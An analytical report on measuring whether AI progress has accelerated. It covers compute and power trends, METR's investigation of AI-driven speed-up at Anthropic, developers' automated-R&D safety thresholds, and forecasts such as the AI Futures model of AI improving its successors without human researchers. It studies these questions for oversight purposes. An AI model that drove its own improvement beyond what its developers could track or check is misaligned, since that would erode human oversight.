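The observed 2.5-fold growth in shipped computing power combines 70% growth in spending with a 49% gain in performance per dollar. A fall to about 1.5-fold growth for a year would therefore mark a break, because it would mean spending on chips had stopped growing. A single quarter is too short to judge, because performance per dollar barely moved until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled with a new generation of chips. Broadcom's shipments of Google's AI chips doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026, according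 to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

The capacity to run AI agents depends on memory and on links between chips, as well as on raw computing power. Epoch AI estimates that this capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year in which computing power grew 2.6-fold.

### Power and grid connections

A data centre can't provide compute until its grid connection or power plant is ready. Large American power plants have taken two to six years to build, so power is one of the earliest indicators of when new compute will arrive. Outsiders learn about these projects site by site, from permits and announcements, and can see a delay only when someone reports it. Developers can also get round a slow connection. For example, Anthropic's suppliers spread 1.43 gigawatts over five sites, using several companies that already had access to power.

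OpenAI is the only leading developer that has published its total power capacity over time. It had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Outside forecasters expected five or six by the end of 2026, which would continue the trend. A figure below three would count as a break, because growth would have fallen from about 3x a year to about 1.5x. The break would affect new models perhaps a year later, after developers had trained on the capacity they already had.

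### The largest training runs

The compute used in the largest training run should be the input closest to capability, since it precedes a model's release by only months, but it has become the hardest input to observe. In mid-2026, the largest run on Epoch AI's list was still xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. At fivefold growth a year, the record should have reached about 5 × 10²⁷ by December 2026. If developers confirmed that no run in 2026 had passed 10²⁷, that would be a break. The absence of a new published record is weak evidence of a break, because developers reveal little about their newest models.

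The limit on the length of training runs has a projected date. Epoch AI found that runs have become 1.4 times as long each year since 2020, and projects that they will reach about nine months around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. Beyond that length, developers do better to start later with better chips and methods. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, training compute would grow 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, doubling every 6.5 months instead of every 5.2. A change that small would take a long time to detect in capability scores, and developers could offset it by using more chips.

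### Why a drop in one input may not reach capability

The size of the largest training run can be a misleading guide to AI progress. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, although GPT-5 was better at tasks such as coding. Developers had previously used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, as for later stages such as reinforcement learning. New reasoning methods made the later stages so productive that models could reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. OpenAI's spending on research compute still rose, from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, because experiments used more compute. More pre-training can also bring little improvement. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes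 that Grok 4 had more pre-training data than any other model but was not judged markedly better than smaller ones.

Epoch AI wrote in September 2025 that compute for reinforcement learning was growing perhaps tenfold every four months. It said this growth could not continue for much more than a year, because reinforcement learning would by then take up a large part of the total compute budget. Fourteen months later, the ECI was at the top of its expected range. Either the limit took effect and developers made up for it elsewhere, or its effect has yet to show in released models.

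Developers can also shift compute between research and serving customers. OpenAI used about half of its compute for research in 2025, a smaller share than in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to produce AI output grows three- to fourfold a year, while demand for it grows about tenfold. If developers moved chips from research to serving customers to meet that demand, progress could slow even as capital spending boomed. Moving chips back to research could allow progress to continue through a fall in spending.

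These shifts have limits, which an identity makes visible:

compute per second for the largest run = world's AI compute × developer's share × share of that used for the run.

A developer can offset a slowdown in the world's compute by taking a larger share of that compute, or by giving its largest training run a larger share of its own research compute. Neither share can exceed 100%, so this works only for a while. Suppose world compute grows 2.5-fold a year and a developer wants its largest run to grow fivefold. The product of the two shares then has to double every year. A developer with about 12% of the world's compute might triple its share. If its largest run uses a tenth of its research compute, as Whitfill and colleagues assume in one of their checks, it might raise that share fivefold. Together these allow a 15-fold increase, or almost four years of doubling. Few developers would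 go that far, because cutting experiments would hurt later models. A break in chip supply in 2027 could therefore slow the growth of the largest training runs at any time from 2028 to 2031. It could affect capability later still, or not at all if better algorithms made up the difference.

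## Investigation inside a developer: the acceleration at Anthropic since October 2025

Outsiders can estimate how many chips a developer has, but they see its models only when it releases them. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff worked inside Anthropic to find out whether its models were improving faster than before and how much of any speed-up came from AI. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, staff surveys, and records of training compute, algorithmic efficiency, headcount, code and spending on AI agents. They also interviewed about 15 people, though the interviews left out some particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic declined to share data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks.

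METR took no payment, but Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public. Zvi quotes METR as saying it submitted about 100 pages. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its broadest conclusions freely and disclose which of them depended on removed material. Sam McCandlish, a cofounder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argued, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that an exact account of the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

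### About twice the old pace

The main public evidence of the acceleration is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

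The whole statistical interval lies above 1, so the scores are good evidence of some acceleration, but not of a full doubling. If the errors are roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the true ratio exceeds 2 is about 40%. By the lag formula used earlier, distinguishing a ratio of 1.9 from 2 would take about three and a half years of scores after the break, rather than one year, even if the old slope were known exactly.

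The result also depends on the choices made in analysing the scores. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's alternative choices gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. The slope of Epoch AI's public index rose by a similar factor between October 2025 and June 2026.

METR offers two possible explanations for the gap between 1.4 and 1.9. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The first would make the acceleration look larger than it was. For example, if the measured baseline was a quarter below the pace one should have expected, a true ratio of 1.4 would appear as almost 1.9. If the second explanation is right, Anthropic's own series may be the better guide to real ability.

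### Why unreleased models changed the picture

The main evidence against reading the public scores as a single jump at Claude Mythos, Anthropic's line of most capable models, comes from models Anthropic has not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July 2026, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October.

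Later models can help distinguish a one-off jump from a steeper slope. Suppose the pace doubled in October 2025. A model released six months later would be six months of ordinary progress ahead of the old trend, but a one-off jump of that size would produce the same lead. After a jump, the lead would stay at six months. If the slope changed, it would grow to nine months by July 2026 and to 12 by October. With noise equal to about two months of progress, as in the earlier examples, a July model would hardly distinguish the two explanations, but by October their predictions would differ by three times the noise.

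Outsiders can make this comparison only after a release, which adds to the detection lag. They also can't simply replace capability scores with commercial data. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the revenue of frontier AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total growth would speed up as Anthropic's share rose, even if neither company's growth did. If the slower company starts with ten times the revenue of the faster one and they grow 3.5-fold and tenfold a year, their total grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third.

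### Thirteen months from the break to the estimate

Anthropic's published estimates rose with newer models. Zvi cites a figure of at least 1.5 from the system card (the technical report that accompanies a release) for Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before Zvi wrote. The card for Haiku 5.5 gave about 1.7. According to Infobae, METR said its own figure of 1.9 was higher because it included new models that Anthropic had not yet released.

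| Estimate of the acceleration | Published | Time since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 (Opus 5.5 system card) | Around the end of September 2026 | Almost 12 months |
| 1.7 (Haiku 5.5 system card) | By early November 2026 | About 12 months |
| 1.9 (METR) | 5 November 2026 | 13 months |

The delay is about what the lag formula predicts. If a single developer produces four informative models a year, instead of the eight assumed earlier for the whole industry, a doubling takes about nine months to reach two standard errors and 12 months to have a 90% chance of reaching them. Access to unreleased models provides each data point sooner, but one company trains fewer models than the whole industry.

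The three figures do not establish that the acceleration is itself increasing. The first is a lower bound, and all three lie within METR's interval. Even if the pace changed only once, estimates should scatter around the true ratio as data accumulate, and three rising values in a row can easily occur by chance. METR does cite evidence that some growth rates have recently increased further, as a reason its own figure may be too low.

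Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared successive versions of the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration in its rate of development until after it had occurred. A week later, it added that this had happened before.

### Compute, other causes and AI

Anthropic was already using more compute each year before October 2025, and steady growth in compute contributes equally to the capability trend before and after that date. Compute could therefore explain the steeper trend only if it had started growing faster. METR had the company's figures for training compute and says it is confident that faster compute growth was not the cause.

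In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez argues that the other candidate causes (a hiring spree, a large stock of new data or a research breakthrough) may have started the acceleration but cannot explain why it has lasted so long. A single breakthrough would normally produce a one-time jump, or a period of faster progress that ends once researchers have exploited it. Progress can stay this fast for a year only if some input keeps increasing, as the use of AI in research did.

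METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration, but it stresses that this figure is very uncertain. It thinks that other factors played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's contribution has grown since. The October 2025 date therefore marks when the slope changed, which doesn't tell us when AI began to drive the acceleration. Anthropic drew a similar distinction in its August 2026 risk report, a periodic account of the dangers its models may pose. According to Zinner, the company was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up, but believed its models had been a key factor in sustaining the faster trends.

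This is mostly an argument by elimination, so its strength depends on which alternatives were considered. METR began with some reason to expect no acceleration. Ideas get harder to find and progress depends on compute, so a substantial speed-up would probably require a remarkable increase in some other input. AI labour is an obvious candidate because it increased so much. But other things changed at Anthropic during the same year, and readers cannot check how METR weighed them because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80%.

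### Why staff reports are weak evidence

Anthropic's employees give far higher figures for AI's effect on their work. In informal polls on the company's Slack, users of the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. That was double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae reports that METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into them and because a gain in one person's productivity does not produce an equal gain for the company.

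AI can speed up individual tasks much more than it speeds up research progress. If it makes half of a researcher's work 12 times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged, the researcher works 1.85 times as fast overall. Faster researchers still have to wait for experiments, which need compute. If the rate of progress rises with the 0.4 power of the speed of all research labour, making every employee four times as fast would speed up progress by a factor of 1.7, and doubling the rate of progress would require making them 5.7 times as fast.

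Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a fourfold gain in labour would require AI assistance to be worth as much as having all employees do everything, including meetings, thinking and writing, at four times their normal speed. The author considered it very unlikely that Anthropic's models had achieved this.

Survey results elsewhere also depend on the unit measured. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported gain in the value of the work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR gives tentative reasons to doubt even those answers. The same month, METR (2026) criticised the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its sample size, coarse questions and framing, and concluded that the results provided little information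 about the overall level of risk.

The amount of code engineers produce is easier to measure than their productivity, but it is just as hard to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer contributed eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, and says this almost certainly overstates the true gain. In a July note for METR, Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers, assuming the code was as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree with that conclusion.

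METR says only that the interviews and surveys are consistent with AI having doubled the pace of progress. They would also be consistent with a much smaller effect, so they add little evidence beyond the benchmark scores. They are also not fully independent of those scores, because people who know their company's models are improving quickly may give higher estimates of their own productivity.

### What could make the estimate wrong

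METR lists possible errors in both directions. The acceleration may look too large because Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, because factors other than AI contributed more than METR allowed for, or because the AECI concentrates on tasks whose results are easy to verify. On the other hand, the AECI has at times grown more slowly than AI's real-world effects, and automating more research tasks could speed up progress further.

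METR saw no sign that algorithms, data, or compute for training and experiments would seriously slow progress in the next 12 months. It is not confident about this, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it got more detailed information. It also had to base that view on a year of fast progress, when a bottleneck still some way off would have had little effect on the scores.

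Evidence about bottlenecks matters most for forecasts, but Zvi notes that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of them. Outside forecasters therefore have a public estimate of the new slope but almost none of the evidence about what might change it next.

### Safety rules that depend on a trend

Detecting an acceleration matters in practice because AI developers have rules that apply when progress departs from its expected pace. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages severe risks, has a threshold for automated research. Zinner explains that the threshold is met if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of progress doubles, so that one year brings the gains that would have taken two years at the baseline pace.

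OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also defined thresholds relative to earlier progress. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, AI self-improvement reaches the highest level when a model causes a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and that pace lasts for several months. The framework calls this acceleration a lagging indicator and gives a superhuman research agent as a leading one. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework refers to AI substantially accelerating AI progress, and gives twice the 2020–2024 rate as an example.

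| Developer | Required pace | Baseline | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Twice, observed or expected | Pace expected without much help from AI, and the fastest extended pace seen without it | Plausibly a substantial part of the doubling |
| OpenAI (2025) | Five times, for several months | 2024 | A model causes the improvement |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | For example, twice | 2020–2024 | AI accelerates development |

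Every rule of this kind needs a baseline, and the choice of baseline can determine whether the threshold is met. On Epoch AI's index, the industry's pace had already more than doubled after reasoning models arrived, before the acceleration at Anthropic. A fixed baseline that ends before those models arrived counts this earlier speedup towards the threshold, so the rule depends more heavily on showing that AI caused the measured speedup.

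Anthropic avoids some of this problem by comparing the present with the fastest extended progress it has seen without significant help from AI. But if factors other than AI caused the speed-up of late 2025, one could argue that those months belong in the baseline too, which would shrink the remaining acceleration. The comparison also depends on a hypothetical pace of progress without AI. That pace will become harder to estimate as AI takes part in more of the research, because there will be no recent period without AI to use for comparison.

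A rule also needs a window over which to measure the pace. If the pace doubled overnight, the gain over the past 12 months would be 1.5 times the old annual gain after six months and twice the old gain after a year. A shorter window would show the change sooner, but one strong model could distort the result more easily. Even over a full year, a one-time jump worth a year of progress could double the gain without changing the slope. Over two years, the same jump would raise the average pace by only half.

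The final step is to determine how much of the change is due to AI. METR estimates that the pace rose by a factor of 1.9 and guesses that AI accounts for 80% of the increase. That is 0.72 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would have raised the pace by a factor of about 1.7. At the same percentage, the total would have to reach 2.25 for AI alone to have doubled the pace. Anthropic's policy requires only that automation plausibly explains a substantial part of a doubling and that continuing the trend seems likely to bring still greater acceleration.

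A fivefold threshold is much easier to test than a twofold one. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 makes a ratio of 5 unlikely, even allowing for a poor baseline, but it barely helps to decide whether the ratio is above or below 2. The disadvantage is that the company may have far less time to respond once the ratio crosses the higher threshold.

### Had Anthropic crossed its line?

Anthropic's position changed over nine months. METR found that the February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. By August, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code merged into the company's production systems, but that Anthropic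 did not yet believe research was moving twice as fast.

The private version of the August report was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the overall factor could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

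The disagreement was narrower than the public wording suggested. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. The estimate was 1.97, with errors of several tenths, so neither side could have established its answer from the data. METR's stronger complaint was that the public report understated the acceleration.

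The leading indicator was still useful. It was close to 2 in a report on the models of mid-July, more than two months before Anthropic published a benchmark estimate of at least 1.5. The two measure different things, so the time between them is only a rough estimate of the warning time. But research has to speed up before it can produce better models, so a company that waits for those models' benchmark scores learns about the change after much of the work is done.

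After METR's assessment appeared, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, based on her reading of it and of Anthropic's policy, the company seemed to have crossed the threshold already. On 9 November, Anthropic said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not believe the model met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The next day, it told investors it had determined that the threshold was met. Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, because the first concerns one model and the second rests on what Anthropic expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress.

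Anthropic's policy applies if the company comes to "observe or expect" a doubling. Acting on an expectation removes much of the delay, because the company does not have to wait for a year of fast progress before it responds. At the threshold, it plans to record critical development work more thoroughly, look for threats from staff and AI systems, and test its models' alignment more systematically.

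An expectation is much harder for outsiders to check, however. METR could compare the August claim with internal records, but Anthropic's redactions kept METR from sharing some of the evidence, including forecasts for future models. Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. It has promised its own report on the pace of its progress. If that report included the forecasts, outsiders could compare them with the models' scores once the models arrive.

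## Forecasts and their outcomes: how forecasters allow for a break

Forecasters who cannot see a developer's unreleased models have to decide how to treat a possible break long before public data can confirm it. The simplest method is to weigh the long-run trend against the recent one. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra estimated that the long-run trend implied a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Because progress might have sped up, she raised her median forecast to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours.

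Her median was about 30% of the way, measured in doublings, from the slower trend's projection to the 48 hours that four-month doublings would have produced. This compromise limits the error whichever trend is right, but it implies a pace that neither trend supports. Forecasters can instead keep both trends as separate scenarios and update the odds of each as new models come out.

### Doublings that get shorter

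Some forecasters expect the doubling time itself to keep changing. Suppose the first doubling takes d months and each later one takes r times as long as the one before. Then n doublings take

d · (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r) months.

As r approaches 1, this becomes n · d, the ordinary exponential. If r is below 1, the total can never exceed d/(1 − r), so the time horizon becomes infinite at a finite date. With a first doubling of seven months and r = 0.9, going from one-hour to one-month tasks takes 38 months, compared with 52 on the plain exponential, and the horizon becomes infinite after 70 months. But after three doublings, at 19 months, the curve is only 22% above the plain exponential, too small a difference for METR's measurements to show.

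An infinite time horizon means only that task length no longer limits what AI can do. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) includes this possibility because AI should eventually outperform people on tasks of every length. Ryan Greenblatt argues in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) that a model that reliably notices and recovers from its mistakes can keep working indefinitely, so beyond some point each doubling of the time horizon should be easier than the last. Cotra adds that people usually split year-long projects into pieces of a few weeks, so an AI that can do the pieces might manage the whole. A reader of Todd's post on acceleration objects that junior programmers who can handle tasks of several weeks cannot necessarily lead a project lasting years.

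Greenblatt thinks doubling times are already getting shorter for software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas. He tentatively estimated that the 50% time horizon on such tasks was between a month and several years in March 2026, when METR's estimate for its own tasks was 12 hours. If he is right, a break can be well under way in one kind of work while the main series barely shows it.

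### The structure of the AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published its model in December 2025. It has three stages.

1. AI takes over coding. This stage ends with the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a developer's entire coding staff.
2. AI acquires research taste, the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. This stage ends when AI matches the best human researcher.
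3. AI systems improve their successors without human researchers, until they approach the limits of intelligence.

The model estimates when the Automated Coder will arrive by extending METR's time horizon to a level that the forecaster chooses. It relates the time horizon to effective compute rather than calendar time, so the horizon's pace of growth can change when compute or research does.

| Input | Effect on the forecast |
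|---|---|
| Present doubling time of the time horizon | Sets today's pace |
| How much easier or harder each doubling is than the last | Bends the trend even if effective compute grows steadily |
| Future growth of compute and human staff | Slows the trend if money, chips or recruits run short |
| AI's share of coding and its research taste | Speeds up the trend as AI contributes more research |
| How quickly new ideas become harder to find | Weakens the speed-up from AI research |

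Only some of these inputs rest on data, and the group calls the rest intuitive guesses. One of the model's developers used a present doubling time of 5.5 months, between the long-run figure of seven months and the recent figure of four. Daniel Kokotajlo's results show how much the first two rows matter. With his preferred settings, in which doublings get easier, the model predicted the Automated Coder around 2029. A plain exponential moved the date to 2034, or to 2030 with four-month doublings.

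The feedback from AI speeding up AI research matters most after AI has automated that research. With the median settings, if only research taste improves, each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed takes 20% longer than the last, so the acceleration dies out unless compute keeps growing. In 38% of simulations, each doubling takes less time than the last. Forethought, a research organisation studying the same question, estimates about a 60% chance that software progress keeps accelerating after the initial speed-up. Forethought relies mainly on how quickly research has made AI software more efficient, while the AI Futures Project relies mainly on how quickly AI has moved through the human range of ability.

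The group's earlier model, with median settings and doubling times that get shorter, had put a similar milestone, the superhuman coder, in January 2027. The new model put it in December 2031. About two of the five years came from the new model giving AI a smaller effect on research before coding is fully automated. The old model had left out the growing difficulty of software research and contained a bug. Updated parameters, slower growth in compute and staff, and the need for compute to run experiments added about a year each. The group says these improvements to the model changed its views more than new data did. A forecast can therefore move by years without any change in the trend it extends.

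### One speed-up, two predictions

In December 2025 Kokotajlo considered two explanations for the faster progress since 2024. One was that each doubling had begun to take less time than the last, in which case growth would accelerate further. The other was that developers had been expanding reinforcement learning from a very small base, in which case growth would fall back towards its long-run average once reinforcement learning took up most of the training compute. He favoured the second because progress on other benchmarks had sped up too, and the argument for shortening doubling times does not apply to them. He thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not.

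He also said in advance that he would shorten his timelines if benchmark trends kept their current pace or accelerated, or if AI revenue grew at least fourfold in 2026, and that he would lengthen them if revenue grew twofold or less. About three months later, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), his median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's had moved by a similar amount. A shorter estimate of the present doubling time contributed to the change.

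In a later update, the AI Futures Project reduced its dependence on time horizons, because nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite one would do. It added forecasts based on revenue and on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a developer's engineers. If u is the present uplift, U the uplift at which AI can replace them and d the doubling time of the gain above 1, the wait is

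d · log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1)).

Kokotajlo's medians were an uplift of 2 at the time of the update, an uplift of 20 at the Automated Coder, and a doubling time of five months. Together they give a wait of 21 months until the Automated Coder. A doubling time of 3.5 months, which the group derived from Anthropic's staff surveys, shortens the wait to 15 months. Keeping the five-month doubling time but lowering the present uplift to 1.04, which Kokotajlo considered roughly the lowest plausible value, lengthens it to 44 months. An error in the starting level can therefore matter more here than an error in the slope, unlike in the forecasts based on time horizons.

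The methods based on time horizons, uplift and revenue gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason to be somewhat more confident. The agreement would be stronger evidence if the methods were independent, but he estimated the parameters for all three, and all three use the same projection of effective compute. An error in that projection would move every date in the same direction. The group acknowledges that it may have subconsciously chosen estimates that confirmed its existing views.

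### The same method with a slowdown built in

Erdil also starts from exponential growth, but expects each doubling to take longer than the last. He cites the internet industry as a precedent: its revenue doubled every year on average in the 1990s, then grew about a tenth as fast. He expects the growth rate of AI revenue to fall by about 30% with each doubling, which makes r, the ratio of each doubling time to the one before, about 1.43. If the first doubling takes a year, seven doublings would take 26 years, compared with seven years at a constant pace.

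Erdil goes too far in saying that the exact figure is unimportant because any slowdown would lead to multi-decade timelines. If the first doubling took a year and each later one took 10% longer than the one before, seven doublings would take nine and a half years. His conclusion depends on a large slowdown, and one historical industry is weak evidence for how large it would be.

He also makes a separate argument based on computing power. He expects AI to need, at first, at least as much computing power as the brains of the people it replaces. If chips keep getting cheaper at the present rate, then in 20 years $10 trillion a year could buy about ten times the computing power of all human brains. This supports his 20-year median without relying on a revenue trend, but it depends on AI being no more efficient than the brain at such work.

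Erdil still saw around a 30% chance that remote work would be fully automated within ten years, since unbroken growth in revenue would lead to it. He saw about a 10% chance of a sharp upward break within the decade, in which algorithms would improve ten times as fast for at least a few months while the stock of compute no more than doubled. Neither probability can be scored yet. But he also expected no substantial acceleration of algorithmic progress until AI had automated much of the economy. METR's findings at Anthropic count against that expectation, although a twofold acceleration is far from a tenfold one.

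### Scoring the forecasts for 2026

Several forecasters made statements specific enough to compare with what followed.

| Forecast | Expectation | Evidence by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LessWrong post, early 2026 | Time horizons return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027 | Still doubling about every 3.6 months |
| Cotra, January 2026 | Time horizon of 24 hours at the end of 2026 | About 40 hours in the autumn |
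| Cotra, about a month later | More than 100 hours at the end of 2026 | About 40 hours in the autumn |
| Greenblatt, for 2026 | AI speeds up AI progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 | About 1.7 at Anthropic, from METR's central estimates |
| Todd, May 2026 | Too early to tell whether progress had accelerated | METR dates an acceleration at Anthropic to October 2025 |

The LessWrong post recognised the 2024 break and predicted another in the opposite direction, with growth starting to slow in 2026 and back at seven-month doublings in 2027. The slowdown has not started, but the 2027 prediction could still come true. Like Kokotajlo, the post's author expected reinforcement learning to run into compute limits. Greenblatt had also expected 2026 to be a little slower than 2025. These forecasts were not independent, so their agreement was not strong evidence for a slowdown. Ge and colleagues' logistic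 curve, which also implied a slowdown, had failed by May.

The LessWrong post did better on the causes of the speed-up. Its author inferred that capabilities might depend less on compute than people had thought, which fits what METR later found about training compute at Anthropic.

Cotra had allowed for a faster trend but given it too little weight. She raised her forecast within weeks, after METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 and demonstrations in which agents wrote web browsers and compilers. Her new forecast was probably too high. Reaching 100 hours by the end of the year required a doubling every 3.4 months from a starting point that might also have been too high. Extending METR's autumn figure at its latest pace gives roughly 60 hours. Cotra was right that the faster pace would continue, but her first forecast was too low and her second probably too high. Forecasters who revise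 immediately after a surprising measurement tend to overshoot, because surprising measurements are more likely than ordinary ones to contain a large random error.

### Greenblatt's estimate of the speed-up

In the spring, Greenblatt reversed his forecast for 2026 and predicted faster progress than in 2025. Several models in succession had exceeded his expectations, he had watched agents complete software projects that would take people months, and he expected developers to increase training compute substantially. He also raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%.

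He still expected AI to contribute only modestly to the pace. In *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), he estimated that AI made engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Engineering is only part of research, and better algorithms supply perhaps 60% to 80% of progress. If they supply 70%, an overall factor of 1.2 means that algorithms improve 1.3 times as fast as before. METR's central estimates put the overall factor from AI at about 1.7, which would require algorithms to improve twice as fast.

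According to Zvi, Greenblatt expected 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. This now looks too low for Anthropic, though METR would not be surprised by a total acceleration of only 1.3, and AI's share of that would fit Greenblatt's range. His April estimate also described weaker models. He noticed the change of direction about seven months before METR published its estimate, but he underestimated how large the change was. He was also partly right for the wrong reason, at least at Anthropic, because he had expected a larger increase in training compute to drive much of the faster progress.

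METR's own staff revised their views later. According to Zvi, the team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration. Rodriguez says the report also changed the minds of some experts who had thought AI was further from improving itself. These changes came more than a year after the break and were based on private records from inside a developer.

### A test with too short a deadline

In the three months before Todd wrote, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and announced Claude Mythos Preview. On Anthropic's index, Mythos represented about six months of progress in two months. Todd listed four explanations: chance, an unusually large training run, general skills that carry over to ever longer tasks, and AI making researchers faster. He found the first two most plausible because he thought AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of only about 1.2.

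He then named five things to watch over the next three months:

- Mythos's time horizon at 80% reliability, which he expected to be around six hours if the model was as far ahead as it seemed
- whether the next one or two major models were also above the trend on the capabilities index
- whether Anthropic's revenue kept growing faster than OpenAI's
- better estimates of how much AI speeds up researchers
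- whether the price of renting compute, up 30% in four months, kept rising

Naming the evidence in advance made it harder to explain away later, but three months was too short, since the lag formula gave about nine months for detecting a doubling at a single developer. When Todd's period ended, the best public score on Epoch AI's index was slightly below the trend line, so a reader who applied the test on time would have leaned towards no acceleration. By then, Anthropic had trained better models that outsiders could not see. METR now attributes most of the acceleration to AI, the explanation Todd doubted. But METR also thinks AI's share has grown over time, so Todd may have judged the spring correctly and still missed what followed.

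### Grading a whole scenario

The AI Futures Project also compares events with *AI 2027*, which gives dated values for many quantities. In mid-2026, the group estimated that reality was moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. At 75%, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. This method measures the pace directly, but it assumes that the rest of the scenario will unfold as written, only more slowly.

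The grade also depends on the quantity measured. In the group's assessment, the research speed-up was well behind the other quantities, partly because the group had lowered its estimate of the speed-up at the start of the scenario. In November, Zvi judged METR's estimate of the speed-up to be several months ahead of the scenario. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes almost the opposite, because the 80% time horizon inside OpenAI has grown far more slowly than in *AI 2027*.

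Some forecasts give a date but no data series for checking whether they are on course. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, according to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*. The company meant systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Greenblatt had to make this description more concrete before he could explain his scepticism. Without more concrete conditions, two people could agree on every benchmark score in early 2027 and still disagree about whether the forecast came true.

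### What surveys can show about a change of pace

Most surveys of AI experts ask when AI will reach a milestone, and the answers depend heavily on the wording. In a 2023 survey that the AI Futures Project cites, AI academics gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of every occupation. The project also cites a combined forecast from the prediction sites Metaculus and Manifold, which gave a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030. A single date does not show whether forecasters expect steady progress or rapid progress followed by a slowdown.

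METR's survey of technical workers in spring 2026 is more useful here because respondents answered the same question about three dates. The median respondent estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and expected it to make their work 2.5 times as valuable in March 2027. By these estimates, the gain above 1 had more than tripled in a year, but respondents expected it to grow by only half in the next. In the AI Futures Project's terms, the gain's doubling time would lengthen from 7 months to about 20.

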